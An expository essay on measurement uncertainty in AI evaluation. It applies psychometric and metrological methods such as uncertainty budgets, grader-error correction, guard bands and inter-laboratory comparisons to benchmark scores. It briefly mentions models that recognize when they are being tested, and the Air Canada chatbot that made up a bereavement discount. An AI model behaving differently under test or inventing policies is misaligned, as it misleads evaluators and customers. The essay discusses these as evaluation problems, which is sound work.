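Psychometricians calibrate school tests on thousands of mostly unconnected pupils from a population they can describe. AI evaluators have far fewer models to test and far more questions. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions with properties taken from six real benchmarks. Classical estimation methods sometimes failed because there were too many questions. Faster methods could handle the number of questions, but gave unreliable rankings and question estimates when there were few models or their capabilities didn't follow a normal distribution.

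Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They split their models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the steepest slopes in one half, and estimated those questions' slopes again in the other. On the AdvBench benchmark, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent steepness, so a tester who skips such a check may well mistake chance for a property of the questions. Adding mild prior assumptions about plausible slopes raised the share kept to 68%.

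Models are also related by descent. Sühr and colleagues note that a public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many of them derived from very few originals. A thousand fine-tuned copies of one Llama model are therefore not a thousand independent test-takers. Zheng and Yang limited the number of models per uploader and kept each uploader's models together, which helps. But both of their halves contain descendants of the same five families, so agreement between the halves doesn't show how a sixth family would behave. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its model families are a working grouping and not a random sample of all possible families, so its uncertainties are valid only if its statistical model is correct.

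Some researchers enlarge the sample by running the same model many times. In *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues compared 931 school students with six chatbots on 22 chemistry questions, running each chatbot 20 times. The average scores were similar, about 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but scores on individual questions could be very different. On one question the students scored 92% and the chatbots 48%, and on another the students scored 48% and the chatbots 98%. One of the study's two statistical methods flagged 10 of the 22 questions as functioning differently for students and chatbots, even when it counted only effects above a minimum size.

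Differences this large are convincing for these six chatbots. The significance tests are less convincing, because 20 runs of one chatbot aren't independent in the way that 20 students are. If the correlation between runs of the same chatbot on a question is 0.8, the 120 runs contain only as much information as about 7 independent test-takers (120/(1 + 19 × 0.8)). Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for false alarms by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students. This is a good check on the rest of the procedure, but it can't detect this problem, because randomly chosen students answer independently of each other.

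If each run starts afresh, a model can take the same test in English and Swahili without remembering it. The tester can also change the format, the order of the answers or the available tools and measure how each change affects the same model. A pupil would remember the test from the first sitting, so psychometricians have to infer from statistics much that AI evaluators could find out by experiment.

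### AI evaluation as social-science measurement

The best-known argument that AI evaluators should borrow from psychometrics is Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They point out that many computer systems rely on attributes nobody can observe, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending, and measure them through convenient stand-ins, such as arrests. Arrests also depend on where the police patrol, so a difference in arrests between two neighbourhoods may not reflect a difference in crime. Social scientists have long experience with this problem, and Jacobs and Wallach want computer scientists to state the attribute and the assumptions that connect it to the data, then test those assumptions.

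Wallach and colleagues extended the argument to generative AI in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025). They separate four levels. For the bracket sorter, these would be everything people mean by "robust"; an explicit definition, such as "keeps its accuracy in the dust and lighting of a normal factory"; a test with particular photographs and a formula; and the resulting 883 correct answers. People can then argue about each step separately. A factory manager who knows nothing about neural networks can still object that the definition leaves out vibration. Most of the AI standards discussed earlier go straight from the broad idea to whatever test the laboratory prefers.

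The *Conclusion* to Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI evaluation presents the whole subject as a measurement problem in the tradition of psychometrics. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes banks of questions for "latent dispositions", for example to test whether a model abandons a correct answer under social pressure.

Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models human tests and reading the results as human traits. A test can produce a score even when the trait it was designed to measure is absent. They gave GPT-4 a standard personality questionnaire 100 times. One statement, about being inventive, is meant to indicate open-mindedness. Its loading on that trait was 0.60 in a human sample, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers to the statement. For GPT-4 the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. Average scores wouldn't have revealed this difference.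 Human averages lie near the middle of the five-point scale, and a model that gives the same answer to everything also ends up there because some statements are scored in reverse.

The comparison isn't quite fair, since the human loading describes differences between people and the GPT-4 loading describes differences between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, but the main objection doesn't depend on that treatment. Anyone who claims that a model is open-minded in the human sense needs evidence that the test works the same way for models, and the results provide none.

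Saxon and colleagues go further and would drop general attributes altogether when deciding whether to use a system. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour a bereavement discount that its customer-service chatbot had made up. They doubt that scores for "reasoning" or "common sense" could have predicted this, but think a test built from the airline's own rules might have. They call for a discipline of "model metrology" that would generate such tests on demand. These tests hardly need to be invariant across languages or industries, because nobody outside the airline uses the results. However, the airline learns nothing about systems it hasn't tested.

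Another reply, which Sühr and colleagues attribute to the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, is that benchmarks are for ranking models and do this well without measuring anything deeper. When researchers recreated well-known image benchmarks from scratch, accuracies changed but the order of the models stayed much the same. Zheng and Yang's stable overall rankings also support Hardt. But they found that the order of nearly tied models was close to a coin toss, so his defence doesn't cover the close comparisons that attract the most attention on leaderboards.

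These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Wallach and colleagues' four levels don't require a human attribute at the top, and Sühr and colleagues use psychometric methods to argue against tests designed for humans. It is probably better to keep the psychometric methods and look for attributes on which models themselves differ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this with their safety benchmarks. They found that one general "safety" attribute explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three attributes, including how readily a model refuses requests, explained 77%.

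### How a physical laboratory deals with other influences

Metrologists have the same problem with almost every instrument. They call anything that affects the relation between the reading and the result, without being what they want to measure, an influence quantity. One is air density, which enters the factory's buoyancy correction. In grams, the correction is

mass × air density × (1/density of the bracket − 1/density of the weights)

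For a 92 g aluminium bracket, this is 92 × 0.0012 × (1/2.7 − 1/8.0), or 0.027 g. In a mountain laboratory with thinner air, at 0.0010 g per cubic centimetre, it is 0.023 g. The formula also works for objects that nobody has weighed before, if someone knows their density.

AI evaluators have no counterpart of density, because nobody knows a property of a language model that predicts how many points it will lose to an unfamiliar answer format or a Swahili translation. They have to measure each effect separately for each model. This is easy for formats, because a tester can run the model in several of them. For leaked questions, a developer could train two copies of a model, one with the test questions and one without, but outsiders can't do this with a model whose training they don't control. Sühr and colleagues mention a different remedy, giving every model extra training on the test's kind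 of task before comparing them. A physical laboratory does something similar when it leaves all its samples in the same room overnight instead of correcting each one for temperature.

Both remedies are hard to apply when a model recognizes that it is being tested. To correct for this, an evaluator would have to know how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, which is what the test was supposed to find out. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by Song, Xue and colleagues, lists better metrology for AI risk as an open problem, and notes that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple design choices. When a physical laboratory can't correct for an influence, it includes that influence in the stated uncertainty of the result.

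## Building an uncertainty budget for an AI test score

Suppose an airline tests a customer-service chatbot on 500 questions about the airline's rules. The chatbot scores 0.80, and the supplier's contract requires at least 0.75. If testers report any uncertainty for such a score, it usually covers only how much the score might change with a different 500 questions. But the score also depends on the wording of the chatbot's instructions and on mistakes in marking the answers. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) describes how to account for such influences.

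*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) proposed treating benchmarks as instruments. A metre rule is too coarse to show which of two sheets of paper is thicker, and a dataset may likewise be too coarse to distinguish two similar systems. Yet researchers commonly compare two systems on a dataset without reporting whether it can detect a difference as small as the one between their scores.

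### The procedure

A laboratory that follows the GUM first writes a measurement model, an equation that gives the result in terms of everything it depends on. For the bracket, the mass is the balance's reading plus a calibration correction plus a buoyancy correction. The laboratory then assigns each input a best estimate and a standard uncertainty, which is an uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation.

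The laboratory can find a standard uncertainty in two ways. In a Type A evaluation, it statistically analyses repeated observations, such as ten weighings of the bracket. In a Type B evaluation, it uses any other knowledge, such as a calibration certificate or a manufacturer's stated limits. A Type B evaluation can be more reliable than a Type A one, because a certificate that summarises thousands of weighings is better evidence than three weighings by the laboratory itself.

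Some inputs affect the result more than others, so the laboratory multiplies each input's uncertainty by a sensitivity coefficient, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input. In the buoyancy formula, the coefficient for air density is 92 × (1/2.7 − 1/8.0), or about 22.6. If the air density is uncertain by 0.00005 g per cubic centimetre, the mass is uncertain by about 0.001 g.

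The laboratory then squares these contributions, adds the squares and takes the square root to get the combined standard uncertainty. Contributions of 0.03 and 0.04 combine to 0.05, and a third contribution of 0.005 would barely change that. If the errors in two inputs are correlated, the laboratory also adds twice their covariance, multiplied by both sensitivity coefficients, to the sum of squares. Finally, it multiplies the combined standard uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty. If the errors are roughly normal, the interval from the score minus the expanded uncertainty to the score plus it has about 95% coverage.

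The airline has to start by specifying its measurand. Say it wants the share of questions like last year's that the chatbot answers correctly, averaged over the ways the airline might word the chatbot's instructions, with an expert on the rules deciding what is correct. It draws 500 questions at random from last year's records and writes five templates for the instructions. The chatbot answers 100 questions under each template, and a language model grades the answers. The measurement model is

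p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b) + d

Here q is the share of answers that the grader accepts, a is the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate), and b is the share of right answers it rejects (the false-negative rate). The last term, d, corrects for the effect of wording. The airline estimates d as zero because it has no reason to think its five templates are unusually good or bad, but this estimate still has an uncertainty.

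### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the true share of right answers is p, the grader accepts a share 1 − b of those and a share a of the rest:

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Solving this for p gives the fraction in the measurement model. To use it, the airline needs to know a and b. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, recommends validating automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). So the airline's expert marks 500 other answers from the same chatbot and finds 400 right and 100 wrong. The grader rejects 20 of the 400 and accepts 5 of the 100, which puts both error rates at 5%.

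In the test itself, the grader accepted 385 of the 500 answers, or 0.77. The corrected score is (0.77 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.05), or 0.80. The correction raises the score because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the grader wrongly rejects more answers than it wrongly accepts, even though the two error rates are equal.

The correction has its own uncertainty. The grader may make more or fewer mistakes than usual on the 500 test answers, which contributes 0.011. The airline also knows the error rates only from a sample, which contributes another 0.011. The combined uncertainty is 0.015. According to the sensitivity coefficients, an error of one percentage point in the false-negative rate moves the corrected score by 0.89 points, whereas the same error in the false-positive rate moves it by only 0.22. If the expert has more time, checking additional right answers would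 therefore help most.

Grading errors make the result less certain, because the formula divides by 1 − a − b. With both error rates at 5%, this enlarges the chance variation in q by 11%. With both at 20%, it enlarges it by two-thirds. With both at 50%, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, because the grader's verdicts are no more informative than coin tosses.

The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the test as in the validation sample. That assumption could easily be wrong if the airline had borrowed the error rates from a study of another chatbot. Suppose its own chatbot phrases right answers in an unusual way and the grader rejects 8% of them instead of 5%. The corrected score should then be 0.83, and the error from using 5% is almost twice the 0.015 in the budget. This is a failure of invariance in the grader, and the International Network's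 advice to check graders for bias is partly a defence against it.

Experts make mistakes too. Welty and colleagues use the example of WordSim, a benchmark of 353 word pairs. Its creators asked at least 13 people to rate the similarity of each pair, hoping that the average would smooth out subjective differences, and included one pair twice to test the raters. An airline could similarly have two experts mark some of the same answers. But averaging only helps if there is a right answer. Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that one clinician may find an AI system's explanation sound while another finds it unacceptable. Neither is necessarily mistaken, so a false-negative rate for explanations would depend on which clinician judged them.

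### The budget

The airline can now list its sources of uncertainty:

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Type A: √(0.8 × 0.2/500) | 0.018 | 51% |
| Wording of instructions | Type A: 0.02/√5 | 0.009 | 13% |
| Correction for grader error | Type A: validation sample | 0.015 | 36% |
| Combined | Root of the summed squares | 0.025 | 100% |

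The 0.02 is the standard deviation of the chatbot's accuracy over the five templates, which the airline knows from a larger trial. Dividing it by √5 gives the uncertainty of the average, if one can treat the five templates as a random draw from all the wordings the airline might use. With a coverage factor of 2, the result is 0.80 ± 0.05, compared with ± 0.036 from sampling alone.

A standard deviation estimated from only five templates is uncertain by about a third. The GUM has a formula for deciding whether such a poorly known entry calls for a larger coverage factor. Here the entry is a small part of the total uncertainty, so a factor of 2 is still fine. It is also reasonable to assume normal errors for a score of 0.80, but not for a handful of failures in thousands of trials, where the exact intervals used for failure probabilities are safer.

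A Type B entry might come from the supplier's statement that moving the chatbot to other servers changes its score by at most 0.01 in either direction. If every value in that range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 0.01/√3, or 0.006. Including it raises the combined standard uncertainty from 0.0250 to 0.0257, so the airline could leave it out without misleading anyone.

A different measurand would need a different budget. If the airline has already decided which template it will use, it should test that one, and the wording entry disappears. If it tests a single template but wants a claim about all wordings, the entry is the full 0.02, and the result becomes 0.80 ± 0.06. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also describes evaluations that aim to find the best a model can do. In these, testers adjust the prompt until the model performs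 well, so a low score under a poor prompt only means they need to keep adjusting, and it isn't part of the spread.

The airline can use the budget to work out what is worth improving. Quadrupling the number of questions would halve the first entry, but the combined uncertainty would fall only from 0.025 to about 0.018. With unlimited questions, the sampling error would fall to zero, but the combined uncertainty would still be 0.014 because the five templates and the expert's 500 answers would not change.

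### Questions and errors that go together

The first entry assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose the airline had instead taken five questions from each of 100 customer conversations, and that a chatbot that misunderstood one question in a conversation tended to miss the others. If results within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, the sampling variance is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, times as large. The entry rises from 0.018 to 0.027, which is more than the total uncertainty in the original budget.

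Covariance can also reduce the uncertainty of a comparison between two scores. If two chatbots with similar scores answer the same 500 questions, both will tend to do badly on the hard ones. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the sampling uncertainty of the difference between their scores is 0.018, compared with 0.025 if each had answered its own questions. If the grader treats both chatbots alike, a mistake in its error rates also shifts both scores by nearly the same amount and mostly cancels out in the difference. It is therefore often easier to show that one system is better than another than to show that either has passed.

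### Counting the same variation twice

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the chatbot may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Suppose the airline repeats the whole test with the same questions, and the share of right answers has a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs. Adding this as a fourth entry would raise the combined uncertainty from 0.025 to 0.027.

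This would count the run-to-run variation twice. The 0.16 in the first entry (0.8 × 0.2) is the total variance of a single right-or-wrong result. In this example, the chatbot's inconsistency contributes 0.05 of it (0.01² × 500), and differences in difficulty between questions contribute the other 0.11. A separate entry for runs is correct only if the entry for questions excludes run-to-run variation. The entries are then 0.010 for runs and 0.015 for questions, which combine to the same 0.018.

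Repeating the test still helps. If the airline averages five runs, the 0.05 falls to 0.01 and the sampling entry falls to 0.0155. Even unlimited runs would only reduce the sampling entry to 0.0148, because they would all use the same 500 questions.

The spread between templates can also include run-to-run variation. A score on 100 questions has a chance uncertainty of 0.04, so five templates whose real accuracies have a spread of 0.02 would show a spread of about 0.045. Treating all of that as the effect of wording would overstate the effect more than twofold, which is why the airline needed its larger trial. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a larger trial. It treats each template as having its own unknown success rate and fits a distribution of these rates to a small number of trials. For pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, its estimates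 from five trials per task tracked a reference based on 80.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Someone interested only in those 500 questions has no uncertainty from sampling questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report that NIST published in February as AI 800-3, formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all the questions that might have been in it. These two measurands can have the same estimate but very different uncertainties. Without the contributions from wording and grading, the standard uncertainty from one run of the chatbot is 0.010 for benchmark accuracy and 0.018 for generalized accuracy. With five runs, these fall to 0.0045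 and 0.0155.

Many testers average the results over the questions, divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions, and don't specify which accuracy they mean. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, an online summary of the report, this gives a valid interval for generalized accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The choice of accuracy can change the conclusion, since some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those cases, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but there wasn't good evidence that it would be better on similar ones.

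Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models. A simple version has the same formula as the Rasch model, but question difficulty is a random effect, meaning that the analyst treats it as a draw from a distribution, usually a normal one. After estimating that distribution, the analyst can calculate how well a language model would do on questions nobody has written yet.

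In Keller and colleagues' real and simulated data, the mixed models gave about the same generalized accuracies as simple averages, with narrower intervals. But this gain depends on the models' additional assumptions being roughly right. NIST says the method offers some ways of checking them. For an airline with one chatbot and no data on other models, the simple average is probably the better choice.

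Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation within each question. The AI models that NIST compared averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a small table of penguins and one on whether logical arguments are valid. Results for each question were more consistent on the penguin task than on the logic task, but the differences between questions were larger.

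The difference affects whether testers should write more questions or repeat the ones they have. Two extreme tasks, each with 100 questions and an average score of 83%, illustrate this. In the first, a model always passes the same 83 questions and always fails the other 17. In the second, it has an 83% chance of passing each question. A single run gives a standard uncertainty of 0.038 for generalized accuracy on both tasks. Five runs leave it at 0.038 on the first task but reduce it to 0.017 on the second. Testers would therefore do better to write more questions about penguins and to run the logic questions more often.

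The estimated difficulties can reveal problems with the benchmark itself. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, but a question's estimated difficulty was only weakly related to the level its writer had assigned. People and language models may find different things hard, or the writers may have misjudged the difficulty.

Other researchers have begun to use similar methods. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives every prompt its own random effect, so that repeated runs of one prompt don't count as independent evidence. *AI Cartography* (2026) uses generalizability theory, the closest thing psychometricians have to an uncertainty budget. The paper splits the variation in benchmark scores between a model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor and the form of deployment, much as an examiner would split the variation in pupils'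 marks between questions, markers and occasions.

### How large the entries are in practice

Testers seldom publish the variances needed for an uncertainty budget, but some can be calculated from other results. On the Princeton group's tracker of AI agents, two attempts at the same task agree roughly 72% to 92% of the time. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, two attempts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of a single attempt. The average variance within tasks is therefore half the disagreement rate, or between 0.04 and 0.14. The chatbot's 0.05 would be near the low end of this range. On a benchmark of 165 tasks, the score from a single run would have a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points from inconsistency alone, which is enough to change the order of many agents on a leaderboard.

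The effect of wording varies too much for a standard allowance. The chatbot's 0.02 looks small compared with the spread of Mistral Large 4's scores on AlienBench. But chance caused part of that spread, so one can't just divide the spread by √6 and enter the result in a budget.

Grading is the entry that testers are most likely to leave out, and it affects some figures more than others. In its comments to NIST, Princeton University reports that grading errors in the τ-bench customer-service tests distorted measures of agents' self-knowledge more than measures of accuracy. For example, an agent that is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence has no gap between its confidence and its accuracy. If the answer key wrongly fails 5% of its right answers, its accuracy appears to be about 90%, a fairly small error, but the gap appears to be about 5 points. When the Princeton group removed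 tasks with known grading errors, almost all agents scored better for predictability. Changing the language models that write, check and mark the questions can also change a result considerably, as it did in Thakur and colleagues' study of rewording.

### What NIST asks evaluators to report

NIST published the first draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The International Network's July guidance still refers readers to the initial draft. The guidance would be voluntary in either draft or final form.

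The NIST draft recommends that evaluators document what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures their target directly or is only a proxy. It also recommends quantifying uncertainty with standard errors or confidence intervals (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*) and making qualified claims that stay within the benchmark's scope. Finally, it suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, so that a reader could calculate much of the uncertainty budget independently.

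The draft's statistics draw on NIST's general guide to measurement uncertainty, so AI testers and calibration laboratories would at least start from the same ideas. In the draft, variation from the randomness in a model's answers adds to variation from the choice of questions. Both belong to the first entry in the airline's budget. According to the draft, prompt format and task conditions may add further random or systematic variation, which an analysis may not account for. Princeton University calls for evaluators to go further by deliberately varying such factors and reporting the effects.

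An evaluator could therefore follow the draft's basic advice, report 0.80 ± 0.036, and add a sentence about prompts. This would be a clear improvement on most published scores, but it would omit almost half of the variance the airline knows about. NIST's own testing has a similar gap. Its report on the pilot of its contextual robustness index (NIST, 2025) lists capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty as work still under way.

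### Applying a pass mark

The airline chatbot's score of 0.80 is 0.05 above the pass mark of 0.75. If the errors are normally distributed, the risk that its true score is below the pass mark depends on how many standard uncertainties that margin represents. With the full budget, the margin is two standard uncertainties and the risk is about 1 in 44. With sampling uncertainty alone, it is 2.8 standard uncertainties and the risk is about 1 in 390.

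These probabilities assume that the airline knew nothing about the chatbot before the test. Suppose it knows from experience that chatbots of this kind have true scores around 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A score of 0.80 is then more likely to be partly due to good luck. Combining this experience with the test result gives a best estimate of 0.78 with a standard uncertainty of 0.022, and the chance that the true score exceeds 0.75 falls to 91%.

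The simplest decision rule in JCGM 106, the JCGM's guide to conformity assessment, is to accept any system whose measured value meets the limit. A chatbot that scores exactly 0.75, the minimum, would then pass, although there is a 50% chance that its true score is lower. ISO/IEC's draft on statistical robustness testing requires testers to use this rule, so the bracket sorter passed with a measured drop of 7.7 points against a limit of 8, despite an uncertainty of 1 point.

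A guard band is a safety margin between the limit in the requirement and the limit that the tester applies to the measured value. If the airline makes it as wide as the expanded uncertainty, it accepts only scores of at least 0.80, and its chatbot just passes. If the budget included only sampling uncertainty, the airline would accept any score of at least 0.786 under the same rule. The bracket sorter would need a measured drop of at most 6 points to pass, so it would fail.

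The guard band protects the buyer, but it also makes more good chatbots fail. A chatbot whose true score is 0.80 is good enough for the contract, but half the time it will measure below 0.80 and fail. Without the guard band, it would fail only about 2% of the time. JCGM 106 calls the chance of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A wider guard band lowers the consumer's risk and raises the producer's. This gives the supplier a reason to pay for a better test. If the standard uncertainty were half as large, the acceptance limit would be 0.775 and the same chatbot would pass 98% of the time.

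A regulator who has to prove a violation would put the guard band on the other side. Police do this when they subtract a margin from a speed reading before issuing a fine, to be sure that the driver was speeding. For the chatbot, a score below 0.70 would then be clear evidence of failure and a score above 0.80 clear evidence of success, while scores in between would be undecided. Laws that demand an "appropriate level" of accuracy would have to settle both what the level is and who bears the risk in that middle range.

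### What a budget leaves out

The 98% holds only for questions like last year's. Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues note in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* that benchmark prompts are generally not a random sample of the uses people care about, and that those uses differ from one another. The airline sampled its own records, so its test is more representative than most, but its customers may ask different things next year. Suppose the chatbot gets 85% of ordinary questions right and 60% of questions about disrupted flights, which make up a fifth of the total, for an overall score of 0.80. If a bad winter doubles the share of questions about disrupted flights, the score falls to 0.75 without any change in the chatbot, and the whole margin is gone.

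The test may also be invalid in a way nobody has noticed. If the questions had leaked and the chatbot had memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it would need to get only 75% of the others right to score 0.80. Another source of uncertainty is definitional, such as whether a correct answer with an outdated link counts as correct.

One view is that none of this belongs in the interval. A standard uncertainty should rest on evidence, and nobody has any evidence about next winter's questions or a leak they don't suspect. The GUM accepts that a laboratory can't include an effect it hasn't recognised. If testers added a guess for the unknown, each would guess differently, and the guesses would outweigh the carefully estimated components of the budget. Improving the definition is a better way to deal with definitional uncertainty. On this view, the airline should report 0.80 ± 0.05 and state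 the conditions under which it holds.

The opposing view is that readers ignore the conditions and remember the interval. Even physicists, with far better instruments, have published intervals that were too narrow. In 1941 Raymond Birge reviewed the available measurements and gave the speed of light as 299,776 km/s, with a stated error of 4. The value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error, because his budget left out effects that nobody knew about. AI testers have less excuse for leaving out leaked questions and shifting inputs, because they have known about them for years.

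Suppose the airline thinks there is a one in ten chance that a fifth of the answers leaked. The chance that the chatbot's true value exceeds 0.75 is 98% if there was no leak and 50% if there was, so the overall chance is about 93%. This figure is better than 98% because it accounts for a possible leak, but it depends heavily on the one in ten estimate, which another expert might put at one in three. A wider interval would not express this uncertainty well, because a leak can only make the score too high. The true value is probably near 0.80 if there was no leak and near 0.75 if there was, so ± 0.06 around a value in between would describe neither case.

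It seems best to keep guesses out of the interval and publish the calculations based on them next to it. The airline would report 0.80 ± 0.05 for questions like last year's, 0.75 if disrupted flights double, and 0.75 if a fifth of the answers leaked. Readers can then judge how likely each case is. An airline that has to accept or reject the chatbot can't leave that judgment open, so it would be wise to use a wider guard band than the budget alone requires.

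## Reference standards, calibration and agreement between laboratories

The airline reported 0.80 ± 0.05 for its chatbot, but it wrote the uncertainty budget itself. If a second laboratory tested the same chatbot on the same kind of questions and got 0.65, at least one of them would have left something out of its uncertainty budget. Laboratories that measure physical quantities find such omissions by measuring the same object and comparing results. They prevent many of them by calibrating their instruments against standards traceable to a common reference.

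### From the kilogram to the factory's balance

The kilogram is defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, and a laboratory needs an elaborate experiment to determine the mass of a real object from that value. One such experiment, the Kibble balance, compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that electrical standards tie to the Planck constant. Another finds the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere by adding up the masses of all its atoms.

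Only a few institutes can do this, so everyone else links their weights to the kilogram through a chain of calibrations. The table shows such a chain for a 100 g weight. The figures below the top line are invented but plausible. The uncertainties combine as in the airline's budget.

| Link | Standard uncertainty added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Kilogram value shared by national institutes | 2 µg | 2 µg |
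| National institute's 100 g standard | 5 µg | 5 µg |
| Calibration laboratory's 100 g standard | 15 µg | 16 µg |
| Factory's 100 g weight | 50 µg | 52 µg |
| One reading on the factory's balance | 10,000 µg | 10,000 µg |

Nearly all the uncertainty in the bracket's mass comes from the last link in the calibration chain, and doubling that uncertainty gives the factory's figure of 0.02 g. The higher links still matter because they let a customer in another country, using a different balance, expect to measure the same 92.00 g.

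In 2017 the best measurements of the Planck constant differed by more than their stated uncertainties allowed. The international committee for mass therefore asked national institutes to use an agreed "consensus value" of the kilogram until the laboratories' results scatter no more than their own uncertainties predict, according to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The committee updates the value after each international comparison, and the current one took effect on 1 March 2026.

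Calibration laboratories then have to pass the change down the calibration chain. NIST's *2100 Lab Metrology Info Hour*, a class for American laboratories, teaches that top-level laboratories should recalibrate their standards or adjust the masses they report. Lower-level laboratories may keep their values if they add an allowance for the change, 34 µg for a kilogram, to their uncertainty budgets.

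### Ten laboratories and one kilogram

The latest comparison ran from September 2024 to December 2025, according to BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025). Ten institutes each used their own experiment to determine the mass of one or two of their kilogram standards, then sent the standards to the BIPM, which weighed them all against one reference weight. Stock, Conceição and colleagues give the full account in *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (2026). They point out that the BIPM's reference has to be stable for this purpose but doesn't have to be accurate. If it were 50 µg too heavy, all ten results would shift by the same amount and the differences between them wouldn't change.

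The travelling standards also had to be stable, so each institute checked its own before and after the trip. Fifteen of the 18 changed by no more than 10 µg. One Chinese standard's result differed from its companion's by 195 µg. Nobody found the cause, and the organisers agreed with the Chinese institute to leave that standard out of the calculation.

The organisers then took a weighted average of the results as the reference value, giving more weight to institutes with smaller uncertainties. To judge an institute's deviation from that value, metrologists divide it by the deviation's expanded uncertainty. A ratio above 1 calls for an explanation.

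| Institute | Method | Deviation | Expanded uncertainty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, United States | Kibble balance | −4.3 µg | 23.6 µg | 0.18 |
| PTB, Germany | Silicon sphere | −7.8 µg | 24.1 µg | 0.32 |
| METAS, Switzerland | Kibble balance | −40.4 µg | 107.5 µg | 0.38 |
| NRC, Canada | Kibble balance | +20.2 µg | 19.8 µg | 1.02 |

The result from METAS in Switzerland is twice as far from the reference value as the result from NRC in Canada, but its deviation is well within the large uncertainty METAS had stated. NRC stated the smallest uncertainty of all, and its deviation slightly exceeds it. This is only weak evidence that NRC overlooked something. Even when 95% uncertainties are estimated correctly, a deviation exceeds the stated uncertainty one time in twenty, so the chance of this happening to at least one of ten institutes is about 40%. A test of all ten results together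 also found no inconsistency.

The committee bases the consensus value on the average of the reference values from the last three comparisons, which was 15 µg below the mass scale in use before 2019. The previous consensus value was 7 µg below that scale, and the committee's rules allow it to limit any one change to 5 µg, so it set the new value at 12 µg below the old scale. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) justifies the limit as a way to keep the value steady while the experiments develop. The resulting 3 µg difference from the average matters little, because the consensus value has a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

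### Three institutes test the same language model

The closest AI counterpart is a series of joint tests by government institutes. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in December 2025. In a pilot in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives their scores, in per cent:

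| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

Singapore's first mathematics score was 6.5 points below the American one, although both institutes had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Once they aligned these details, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

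The remaining gap between the British and American mathematics scores is 1.6 points, and its expanded uncertainty is about the same, so the ratio used in kilogram comparisons is about 1. This ratio makes the agreement look better than it is. The stated uncertainties are about the size that random selection of the benchmark's 1,319 questions would produce, but the institutes used the same questions, so question selection can't explain why they scored the same model differently. The gap of about 21 questions must come from something that neither uncertainty covers, such as the worked examples, the software or the randomness of the model's answers.

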